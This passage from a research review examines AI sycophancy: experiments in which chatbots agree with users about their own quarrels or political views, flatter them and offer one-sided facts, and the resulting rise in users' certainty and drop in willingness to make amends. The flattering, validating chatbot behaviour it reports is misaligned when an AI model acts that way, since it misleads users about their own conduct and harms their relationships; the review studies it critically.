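A reply can also make a user more confident because someone else has heard the story and agrees. In 1987 Danny Axsom, Suzanne Yates and Chaiken played students a recorded speech in favour of probation as an alternative to prison. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones, and the audience on the tape sounded either enthusiastic or unenthusiastic. Students who had little reason to think about the issue agreed more when the audience was enthusiastic, while those who had more reason to think relied more on the arguments.

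An assistant has no audience, but its verdict may do the same job as the applause. The user may even count it as more than one opinion, since the model learned from the writing of a great many people. How much its agreement should count depends on how often it would have agreed with him if he had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact:

Odds that he was right, after the verdict = odds before × (chance of agreement if he was right ÷ chance of agreement if he was wrong)

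Suppose the man thinks there is a 60% chance that he did nothing wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A discerning friend might back people 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. Agreement from that friend triples the odds, which raises the man's estimate to 82%. If an assistant backs people 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence either way and should leave him at 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how he can reason carefully and still end up too sure if he assumes the assistant is as discerning as the friend.

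To isolate this process, researchers could show some users the verdict without reasons or praise and compare them with users who get no reply. If users are applying a rule of thumb, the verdict should influence distracted users more. If they are treating the verdict as evidence, it should lose most of its influence once they learn that the assistant would also have told the sister-in-law she was right.

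### Confidence in one's own thoughts

In 2002, Petty, Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed another process, self-validation, which doesn't require a message to supply new arguments. In self-validation, a thought affects a person's attitude more when the person trusts that thought. In one experiment, participants listed their thoughts about a message and then recalled unrelated occasions when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Those who recalled confidence relied more on the thoughts they had just listed. Across the experiments, greater confidence made attitudes more favourable when people's thoughts were mostly favourable, and less favourable when their thoughts were mostly unfavourable.

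A simplified formula shows how this works:

Attitude = confidence × (favourable thoughts − unfavourable thoughts)

Say the man has five thoughts in his own defence and two against himself, and his confidence in each is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. His attitude is five minus two, times 0.5, or 1.5. Now the assistant tells him that he thinks clearly about difficult situations, and his confidence rises to 0.8. His attitude becomes 2.4, although he has learned nothing about Christmas. If a guiltier man had two thoughts in his defence and five against, his attitude would go from −1.5 to −2.4, so the same compliment would make him feel worse.

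Researchers can use that second case to detect self-validation. If praise works as a simple cue, it should make both men feel more in the right. If it works by raising confidence in their thoughts, the man making excuses should feel more in the right and the man criticizing himself should feel less so. The praise has to be about their judgment in general, because "You're not in the wrong" would give them more confidence in their excuses and probably less in their self-criticism.

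Consulting an assistant follows the order this process requires, with the user's thoughts coming before the praise. A user describing a quarrel types out his account, excuses included, before he reads the reply. *Happiness Versus Sadness as a Determinant of Thought Confidence in Persuasion* (Briñol, Petty and Barden, 2007) used the same order in its experiments, but it tested mood, so extending its findings to praise is an inference.

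Self-validation doesn't fit fully into either route of the elaboration likelihood model. The central route depends on the arguments in a message, but in self-validation the arguments can all be the user's own. Cues matter most to people who think little, but Petty and colleagues found self-validation mainly in people who had thought a lot, since someone with few thoughts on a subject has little to become confident about. The model does include self-validation among the roles a feature can play, but a developer who had heard only about the two routes might overlook it and wrongly conclude that praise is harmless to careful users.

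Agreement may also lead people to think of more reasons for their own view. Chen (2018), in *Personal Issue Importance and Motivated-Reasoning Goals for Pro- and Counterattitudinal Exposure*, ran an experiment and tracked participants' web browsing. People who cared more about an issue gave more reasons for their own view, and exposure to material they agreed with partly explained this link. Participants chose what to read, so the material may not have caused the extra reasons. If it did, an agreeing reply could give a user more supporting thoughts as well as more trust in them. To test this, researchers would need to count the user's thoughts before and after the reply.

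### Feeling clear and feeling correct

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, divide certainty about an attitude into clarity, the sense that one knows what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is valid. Someone might know how they feel about Christmas and still wonder whether they are right to feel that way. In the experiments, people gained clarity by expressing an attitude repeatedly and a sense of correctness by learning that others shared it.

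In a chat with an agreeing assistant, the user states his view several times in his own words, and the assistant endorses it. Stating the view could therefore account for part of any rise in his certainty, and that part would have occurred even if the assistant had only asked him to go on. To find out how much the agreement adds, researchers need a comparison group of people who explain their views to a neutral listener.

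The distinction between clarity and correctness also matters for how people later handle disagreement. *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* reports that people who felt more sure their view was correct were more inclined to send competitive messages in a conflict with someone who disagreed. Feeling clear about what they thought did not predict this. A man who has worked out what he thinks may still be able to listen to his brother, but he is more likely to try to win the argument if he has become convinced that his view is right. Cheng and colleagues' measure of felt rightness is closer to correctness than to clarity, so it captures the kind of certainty that seems more likely to prolong a quarrel.

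### Flattery that people see through

An assistant's praise may affect even users who know that the assistant praises everyone. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew had nothing to do with their work, and the rest received plain feedback. Those who knew the praise was unrelated to their work still felt better, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer than those who received plain feedback. Their responses were much like those of participants who believed the praise. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between the two praise groups.

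Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta suggested in 2010 why flattery may still work on people who see through it. Their participants read an advertisement in which a clothing store complimented their sense of style. The motive was obvious, and participants rated the store lower for it when they had time to think, but their quick, automatic reactions remained favourable. These favourable reactions had more influence on some later responses. On this view, correcting for flattery adds a second judgment without removing the first. If the same happens with AI assistants, users would dismiss the praise when they answer slowly but respond warmly under time pressure.

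People may also be less inclined to look for a motive behind a computer's praise. Punya Mishra compared how people respond to praise and criticism from a computer with earlier findings about human teachers. A student whose teacher praises him lavishly for an easy task may infer that the teacher thinks little of his ability. But Mishra's participants generally took the computer's feedback at face value. In *AI's Honey Trap* (2024), Mishra now worries that assistants that praise users and mirror their beliefs will make it harder for users to encounter real disagreement.

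Most of these results concern how people feel about the flatterer or about themselves. Finding a store more appealing, or even thinking that one did well at a task, is not the same as becoming surer of a disputed opinion. In the quarrel, flattery could make the man surer that he was right, because once he has accepted that he is thoughtful, he may conclude that what he did was thoughtful. It could also raise his confidence in his own thoughts. The flattery experiments did not test either step.

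### Thirty decisions with an agreeable chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether agreement strengthens people's leanings across a much wider range of decisions. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split an investment between savings and shares, and how much tax somebody owes. Seven of the 30 decisions were objective, meaning they had a correct answer. The researchers classed the other 23 as subjective because the best choice depended on what the participant wanted.

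Participants read about a decision and indicated which way they were leaning. In a third of cases, they then made their final choice immediately. In the rest, they first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, both OpenAI models, starting with a ready-made message that stated their leaning. The baseline prompt called for a friendly conversation with short replies. The more sycophantic prompt added one sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide."

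The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and on average it agreed with participants and flattered them in each of the 30 tasks. The added sentence increased the share of supporting considerations to 77%. Given the same opening messages, all 54 other models tested also raised more supporting than opposing considerations.

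Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on choices by comparing people who leaned in opposite directions. In the stranger task, for instance, they calculated the gap between the average amount sent by participants who leaned towards sending a lot and the average sent by those who leaned towards sending little. This gap should widen if agreement pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. Without a chat, it was about one standard deviation, a common unit for the spread of answers. After baseline chats, it was about a fifth narrower because each side had moved towards the other. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

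The table shows how much each chat changed the results, in standard deviations, compared with no chat. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.21 | −0.04* |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.05* | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.04* |
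| Certainty about the choice, objective tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the choice, subjective tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

One of the printed conversations suggests how a sycophantic chatbot could moderate people's choices. A participant was deciding how many dull counting jobs to take on for 25 cents each, and leaned towards more. The baseline chatbot said extra jobs could boost his earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. He had mentioned 20 jobs and settled on 10. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that considerations against people's leanings carry more weight because people are less likely to have thought of them already. With the more sycophantic prompt, the chatbot raised fewer of these considerations, and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

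The researchers also checked which features of the conversations predicted larger gaps between the two sides. The share of supporting considerations was the best predictor, followed by agreement and then flattery. This is some evidence that content matters more than manner, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers varied sycophancy as a whole and how supportive a chat became depended partly on what the participant typed. Among the more sycophantic chats alone, flattery was a reliable predictor, but agreement was not once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated flattery and agreement, and its ratings matched those of human raters only loosely.

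The certainty results are the most relevant to a user who already holds a view, because they show a harm that participants' choices alone do not. After the more sycophantic chats, those choices were no further apart than if participants had not chatted, but people on each side had become more confident that their side was right.

Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty after baseline chats as a sign that participants found the chats informative. This is plausible for the objective tasks, because participants also made smaller errors. But certainty is a poor measure of how informative a chat was. On subjective tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than one and a half times as much as the baseline chatbot did, though it mentioned fewer of the points that participants might have missed. On objective tasks, it raised certainty about as much as the baseline did, but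 participants' accuracy improved less and the improvement was less dependable.

Expressing a view could explain part of the increase in certainty over no chat. The certainty question asked whether a choice was best given participants' preferences, so it probably measured how clear they were about their view as well as how correct they thought it was. But expressing a view can't easily explain why the more sycophantic chatbot had the larger effect, since participants typed about 84 words to each chatbot. That difference could come from hearing only supporting considerations, from the chatbot's verdict, or from participants' greater confidence in their own thoughts. The researchers did not ask participants to list their thoughts, so the data can't separate these explanations.

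People may respond differently when they care more about being right. The participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, about situations an experimenter had set up, whereas the man at Christmas has a relationship and an opinion of himself to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann say that agreement may entrench people's views more where identity or ego is involved. Results for their tasks with a moral side, such as sharing money, did not differ reliably from results for the others, but none of those tasks asked participants to judge something they had already done to a relative.

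The more sycophantic version of the chatbot made participants more certain, but they rated it slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the baseline and were a little less willing to use it again. Liking it more is therefore unlikely to explain their extra certainty.

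## Experiments that change tone, source or warnings

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic prompt changed agreement, flattery and facts together. Other researchers have tried to change one feature at a time, by rewriting a reply in a friendlier voice, telling some readers that a person wrote it, adding compliments, or putting a warning above the chat. If users rely on one of these features as a cue, changing it should change how right they feel or what they intend to do. In most of the experiments, the clearest change was in what users thought of the assistant.

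### The same reply in two voices

Cheng and colleagues tested tone in the first of their three experiments on quarrels (study 2a). Each of 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit, then read a reply that either sided with that person or did not. Half read a reply in a neutral tone, and half read one in the tone of a close friend. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

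On scales from 1 to 7, participants who read an agreeing reply felt 2.07 points more in the right than those who read an opposing one. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.75 to 2.39. Participants who read an agreeing reply were also 1.34 points less willing to make amends. The friendly voice didn't significantly change either rating or the effect of the reply's verdict.

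The experiment could still have missed a small effect of tone. The researchers split participants evenly between the two voices, as they did between the two verdicts, so the margin of error for tone was probably similar to that for the verdict, about a third of a point either way. An effect of that size would still be far smaller than the effect of the verdict.

In the pregnancy replies, the friendly rewriting also strengthened the judgment that the user was not at fault and softened the criticism. Both changes should have made readers feel more in the right, yet the friendly versions made no detectable difference.

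Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes of style are unlikely to work as interventions. Their evidence supports this for removing a friendly tone, but is weaker for removing praise. Even in the neutral voice, the agreeing reply about the pregnancy called the man thoughtful and told him not to feel guilty. No participant read an agreeing reply without this validation, so the experiment can't show what removing it would do.

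Readers rated the agreeing replies 0.64 points higher in quality and were 0.83 points more willing to consult the same assistant again. Tone affected only one rating of the assistant, moral trust, which is belief in its integrity. Agreement raised moral trust by 0.57 points less when the tone was friendly, although this difference only just reached significance. Readers may have been slightly suspicious of an assistant that was friendly and agreed with them, but there was no sign that any such suspicion protected their judgment.

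### A person or a machine as the adviser

In study 2b, 801 participants read the neutral replies from the first experiment. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them and the other half that an AI had.

Participants who believed they were reading a person's advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher and were 0.67 points more willing to return to the adviser. Their moral trust was 1.09 points higher, a larger gain than the 0.68 points that agreement produced in the same experiment. But the human label did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, while agreement raised their sense of being right by 1.55 points.

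The source could still matter in other cases. The "person" was a stranger, so the experiment compared two advisers with no stated expertise. A reply from a family therapist, or from an assistant with a record of good advice, might have had more influence.

Beliefs about the source do seem to matter. The more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more an agreeing reply increased their sense of being right and reduced their willingness to make amends. In study 2a, agreement also increased the sense of being right more among people with positive attitudes towards AI. People who think that machines have no reason to take sides may treat "You're not in the wrong" as an impartial judgment.

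The objectivity result is limited because the researchers measured perceived objectivity without varying it, and participants could judge it only after reading the reply. Perhaps they called the adviser objective because they found the reply convincing. To test whether believing an assistant is objective makes its agreement more persuasive, researchers need to vary that belief and see whether people's sense of being right changes too.

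### A live chat about a real quarrel

In study 3, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. To help them remember one, Cheng and colleagues showed them examples of common quarrels and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts so that opinions could change, and fairly minor ones to limit distress. One version of the model treated the participant's actions as justified, and the other did not.

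The table shows how ratings after agreeing replies differed from ratings after opposing ones. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, voice varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt rightness | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
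| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreement influenced people much less in the live chat than in study 2a. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and have usually formed an opinion already, so the live chat is probably the better guide to ordinary use. The agreeing model's appeal fell less sharply than its influence, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have seen a smaller change than one who tracked users' judgments.

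The effect also appeared in people's letters to the other person. Of those who had received opposing advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing advice. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it provides some evidence beyond ratings on a scale.

The live chat, like the other two experiments, had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Someone who describes what they did and gets no objection or comment may assume that the assistant sees nothing wrong. A group that receives no advice might be a better baseline.

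### Compliments and agreement together

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied compliments more directly. In the experiment, 224 Americans chatted about driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a neutral overview and asked participants for their opinion. One version then took the participant's side, giving arguments for it and playing down opposing points, while the other kept presenting both advantages and drawbacks. Within each version, some participants received warm praise and others a neutral, professional style.

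Reactance is the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Participants' reactance averaged 2.09 with the agreeing chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one. Compliments instead made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, and participants who felt this more strongly also trusted it more.

Combining compliments with agreement made the chatbot seem less genuine. With compliments, participants rated the agreeing chatbot as less authentic than the balanced one (3.55 versus 4.03), but without them they rated it as more authentic (4.09 versus 3.71). The reversal was statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, neither difference would be reliable alone.

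Participants' comments fit the same pattern. Twenty-six of those whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed without complimenting him thought it was responding to the strength of his case ("I was making good points about the future of driverless cars"), but it would have agreed with whichever side he took.

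If users treat obvious flattery as a reason for suspicion, developers who remove compliments but leave the agreement in place could make that agreement more credible. Insincere flattery can still have some effect on people who recognise it, so the net effect of removing it on users' judgment is hard to predict.

Sun and Wang also measured attitudes towards driverless cars before and after the chat, and found no significant overall change. But this test could easily miss the effect of agreement, because if the agreeing chatbot made supporters more favourable and sceptics less so, the changes would cancel out in the average.

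Sun and Wang therefore also looked at whether participants kept or strengthened their original leaning. About seven in ten did so after talking to an agreeing chatbot, and about six in ten after talking to a balanced one. This is weak evidence of influence because the figures include participants whose views did not change at all. The average changes they report were also slightly smaller for the agreeing chatbots. They describe the analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

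The compliments may also have been too subtle for a good test. Participants rated how complimentary the chatbot had been on a 7-point scale, averaging 4.97 with compliments and 4.81 without. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about when agreement seems sincere, but little about how praise affects people's opinions.

### Warmth without agreement

A warm tone does not always make the same arguments more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city planning a flood barrier. A group of experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

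The assistant had the same counterarguments in every conversation. The warm version praised the user's question and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments with references to the user's work, studies or hobbies. The table shows the average drop, in points, in participants' confidence in the experts.

| Assistant | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 |
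| Tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Warmth alone reduced the assistant's persuasiveness by 7.7 points (interval 1.1 to 14.3) after adjustment for differences between participants. Tailoring alone reduced it by about as much. An assistant with both features was not reliably less persuasive than one with neither. The assistant with neither feature was the most persuasive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warmth simply made any message more persuasive.

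Warmth here changed influence without detectably changing appeal, unlike the human label in study 2b. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly affected trust in the assistant or made a detectable difference to decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations. Praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and the personal references may have distracted from the arguments. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and both features made the text easier to read. After adjustment for readability, neither feature had a significant effect alone, although the interaction between them remained. The data therefore don't show whether the features themselves or these side effects caused the results.

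We can learn little about sycophancy from these results, because the assistant never agreed with the user. It did not know what the user had decided, and its task was to cast doubt on the experts. The participants had no personal stake in the budget and had held an opinion about it for only a few minutes. In the pregnancy reply, a warm tone would accompany the message that the man had done nothing wrong, which he was hoping to hear. Warmth might seem natural there but out of place in an argument about flood risks.

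### Warnings about an agreeing assistant

A warning gives the user information about the assistant without changing its reply. If users rely on the assistant's apparent impartiality, a warning should weaken its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who each talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and did not allow it to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

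Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat:

- **AI label:** a statement that the chatbot is AI and not human.
- **Sycophancy warning:** a statement that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact warning:** the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on any rating. The two warnings made the chatbot slightly less appealing. They lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants also became a little less willing to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood, validated and cared for.

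The next table gives the effects on users' judgments and intentions, also in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers are benefits, meaning that users felt less in the right or were more willing to make amends than users who saw no label.

| Banner | Lower felt rightness | Greater willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
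| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact warning | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of the benefits is statistically significant. But Ibrahim and colleagues had decided before collecting the data that they would conclude a label made no meaningful difference only if the upper end of the interval was below 0.15. Of the six results, only the effects of the AI label and the impact warning on willingness to make amends clearly meet this stricter standard. The AI label's interval for felt rightness ends at 0.15 after rounding, and the other three intervals extend past 0.15. The warnings may therefore have made users feel slightly less in the right.

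The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The impact warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and felt rightness by 0.09, which are similar effects even though only one was significant. The contrast is clearer for moral trust, which fell by 0.16 while willingness to make amends hardly changed.

Whether such benefits would matter depends on the size of the harm they are supposed to prevent. Judging from the confidence intervals in Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, the agreeing model raised how right participants felt by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the opposing model, and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 0.25. These figures are rough and the two studies had different participants, but they suggest that even the most favourable value in the table, 0.20, would remove only about a third of the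 effect on how right participants felt.

The effect on willingness to make amends is much smaller, so under the same limit of 0.15, a label could remove about half of it and still count as making no meaningful difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that a banner solves the problem, but does not rule out a small benefit.

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*.

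### Why warnings work better elsewhere

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue for a political position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The chatbots argued against participants' initial views, or for a randomly chosen side if participants were near the middle of the scale. Before the chat, some participants read a warning that language models may have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48% (interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI as a whole.

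In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants were also told that the chatbot intended to persuade them and shown its actual instructions.

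The AI label gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. The same may be true of the label on the agreeing assistant, because people who open a chat window to discuss a quarrel already know they are talking to a chatbot.

The sycophancy warnings did contain new information, so their weak effect needs another explanation. Perhaps people find it harder to argue against a message that supports them. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's intent, participants reported more counterarguing. Someone who wants to resist a political message can often defend an opinion they already have. The man in the pregnancy quarrel would have to argue against himself, using points that the agreeing reply had left out. Even if he read and believed the warning, he might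 not think of those points.

A user might also accept the warning in general but think it does not apply to him. A chatbot that may agree with people who are wrong can also agree with people who are right, and he probably thinks he is right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, citing research on people who accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

Wording may matter too. The political disclosure quoted the instructions behind that conversation, whereas the sycophancy warnings described what the chatbot "may" do. Ibrahim and colleagues told participants only after the study that the chatbot had instructions to take their side. If participants had seen those instructions during the chat, they would have found it much harder to mistake the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion.

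There is some evidence for this second explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a chatbot that argued for a fixed position, so it sometimes supported what a participant already thought. They found no sign that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's intent depended on how much participants had supported the policy beforehand. Some warnings may therefore still work when people like what they are hearing. But the policies were not about participants' own conduct, and a policy argument can be easier to question than an assurance that you did nothing wrong.

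The studies also differed in precision. Both political experiments measured attitudes before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants only after the chat how right they felt, so the ratings reflected both the chatbot's influence and how badly each participant had behaved. An initial rating would have made a small benefit easier to detect.

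### Content and the central route

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether replies agreed with or opposed the user had a large influence on people's judgments, while tone and the human label had no detectable influence. These results don't show that arguments persuaded users through the central route, which involves thinking about a reply's content, because a change of content can influence someone who has hardly thought about it.

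In study 2a, the agreeing and opposing replies differed in both verdict and reasons, and the agreeing replies validated the user while the opposing ones criticised them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agreeing replies may also have made users less willing to make amends by mentioning the other person less often, keeping users focused on themselves. They didn't vary these mentions separately, so the study can't isolate their effect from that of the other differences.

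Readers could have come to feel more in the right in different ways. One might have checked each reason in the reply against the story and found it convincing. Another might have read "You're not in the wrong", assumed that a machine has no reason to lie, and skimmed the rest, using the verdict as a cue. Both would give similar ratings, and a colder tone might not affect either reader.

The experiment's design may have encouraged the second kind of reading. Participants were imagining themselves in a stranger's quarrel, so they had little personal reason to think hard. The researchers then asked them whether their behaviour was right or wrong. The first line of the reply had just answered that question, so participants could repeat the verdict even if they had forgotten all the reasons for it.

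The weak effect of tone is consistent with persuasion through either arguments or surface cues. If readers were thinking carefully, they would have had little need for tone as a cue, but if they were thinking very little, they may have relied on the verdict instead. A plain statement that the user is right is more obvious than tone, and it may be the strongest cue in an agreeing reply.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give different groups the verdict with strong reasons, the verdict with weak reasons, the verdict alone, or the reasons alone. Each would have two matching versions, one agreeing with the participant and one opposing them. The invented figures below show the gap in felt rightness between the two versions under each explanation.

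| Replies compared | Readers follow the verdict (invented) | Readers weigh the reasons (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with strong reasons | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Verdict with weak reasons | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Verdict alone | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Strong reasons without a verdict | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Study 2a resembles the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. Testing the conditions in the other three rows would distinguish the explanations. Real readers' responses would probably fall between the two predictions, and readers given reasons without a verdict might infer the verdict themselves.

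The chatbot's verdict alone could have a large effect even on careful readers, if they treat it as evidence. Such readers should give it less weight once they learn that the chatbot also agrees with people who are wrong, which is roughly the message of the sycophancy warning. But the warning barely lowered users' sense of being right, if at all. This is some evidence that users were not carefully weighing the verdict, unless they thought the warning did not apply to them.

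The same result could mean that the reasons persuaded users. A warning about an adviser's motives does not make the adviser's reasons any worse, so a user who finds them convincing may keep believing them. The result could also mean that users simply enjoyed feeling understood, because the warnings left that feeling intact.

Developers would need different fixes depending on which explanation is right. If the man at Christmas stops reading after "You're not in the wrong", the developer needs to change that opening verdict, since adding his sister-in-law's point of view to the third paragraph will achieve little. If he reads on and weighs the reasons, a more cautious first line will do little if everything below it still supports him.

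## Experiments that separate one-sided facts from validation

To test whether users are persuaded by an assistant's agreement or by the facts it offers, researchers can keep the agreement and remove the facts. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in the last of three experiments on political opinions, which had 3,285 participants in total. They concluded that one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

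### Chatbots that take sides on gun control

In the first experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Three versions discussed gun control. One had no special instructions, one was told to validate and affirm the participant's view, and one was told to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives. The fourth version, the control, discussed owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the chat. This design is better at showing how agreement affects an existing opinion than Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments, because those had no neutral group.

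*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small next to those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, where a chatbot raised support for various policies by 12.6 points. But many Americans have heard the arguments about gun control for years, and people who start near the end of the scale can't become much more extreme.

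The chatbot with no instructions did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Iyer infers that it was not sycophantic. But it may have agreed with people while also telling them enough about the other side to offset the effect of agreeing, as Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot seems to have done.

The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 participants and GPT-5. Summarising all three experiments, Rathje and colleagues report that agreeing chatbots raised extremity and certainty, while disagreeable ones lowered both. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same research more cautiously, writing that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

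Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them over the disagreeable ones. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People who think a speaker is impartial may take three facts in favour of gun control as a fair sample of the evidence, whereas they might wonder what had been left out if they thought the speaker was arguing a case. They would have to ask the opposite question to find out that the sample was one-sided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who suspects that films are getting longer, or shorter, and is likely to be told they are right either way.

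### Agreement with and without facts

The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers dropped the chatbot that had no instructions and made two versions of each of the other two, which gave four ways of discussing a political issue.

| Chatbot | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Supports the user's view and supplies facts | Validates the user's view only |
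| Disagreeable | Challenges the user's view and supplies facts | Challenges the user's view only |

When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the one that agreed with them held more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the one that disagreed. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots supplied no facts. Enjoyment, by contrast, depended on validation.

The two chatbots without facts gave users little more than a verdict. If users simply adopted the verdict they heard, their attitudes should have differed depending on which of these chatbots they used, but there was no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that being told "you're right" is enough to persuade people, at least in politics. But a political verdict tells people little, because they already know that millions of others agree with them and millions disagree. The man who announced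 the pregnancy at Christmas may be telling an outsider his story for the first time, so he could learn more from being told only "You're not in the wrong".

The result is also relevant to self-validation, in which praise makes people trust thoughts they already have. People usually have many thoughts about abortion or gun control before they discuss them, so validation without facts could well have strengthened their views. Agreeing chatbots did lead people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. If the chatbot that validated people without giving facts also had this effect, it improved their opinions of themselves without making their views on the issue more extreme.

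The conclusion that one-sided facts entrench opinions calls for caution, because both comparisons are between an agreeing chatbot and a disagreeable one, and either could have produced the gap. In the first experiment, the two groups of users differed by about five points in how extreme their opinions were, and the disagreeable chatbot accounted for almost half of that difference. Facts may matter mainly when they challenge people's views, since people are less likely to have heard those facts before. Comparing the agreeing chatbot with and without facts would test the claim more directly.

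Second, a significant gap in one pair but not in the other does not establish that the gaps differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap was 5 points with facts and 2 points without, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Only the first gap would be significant, but the difference between the two would be 3 points with a margin of error of about 4, so it could easily be zero. This is more of a concern because the participants were split among several chatbots, with at most a few hundred people in each group.

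Third, a reply without facts can still contain reasons. For example, a chatbot can defend gun ownership on the principle that people have a right to protect themselves. Removing facts may also make a reply shorter and less expert-sounding. The experiment therefore separates facts from validation fairly well, but it does not fully separate a reply's content from its style.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

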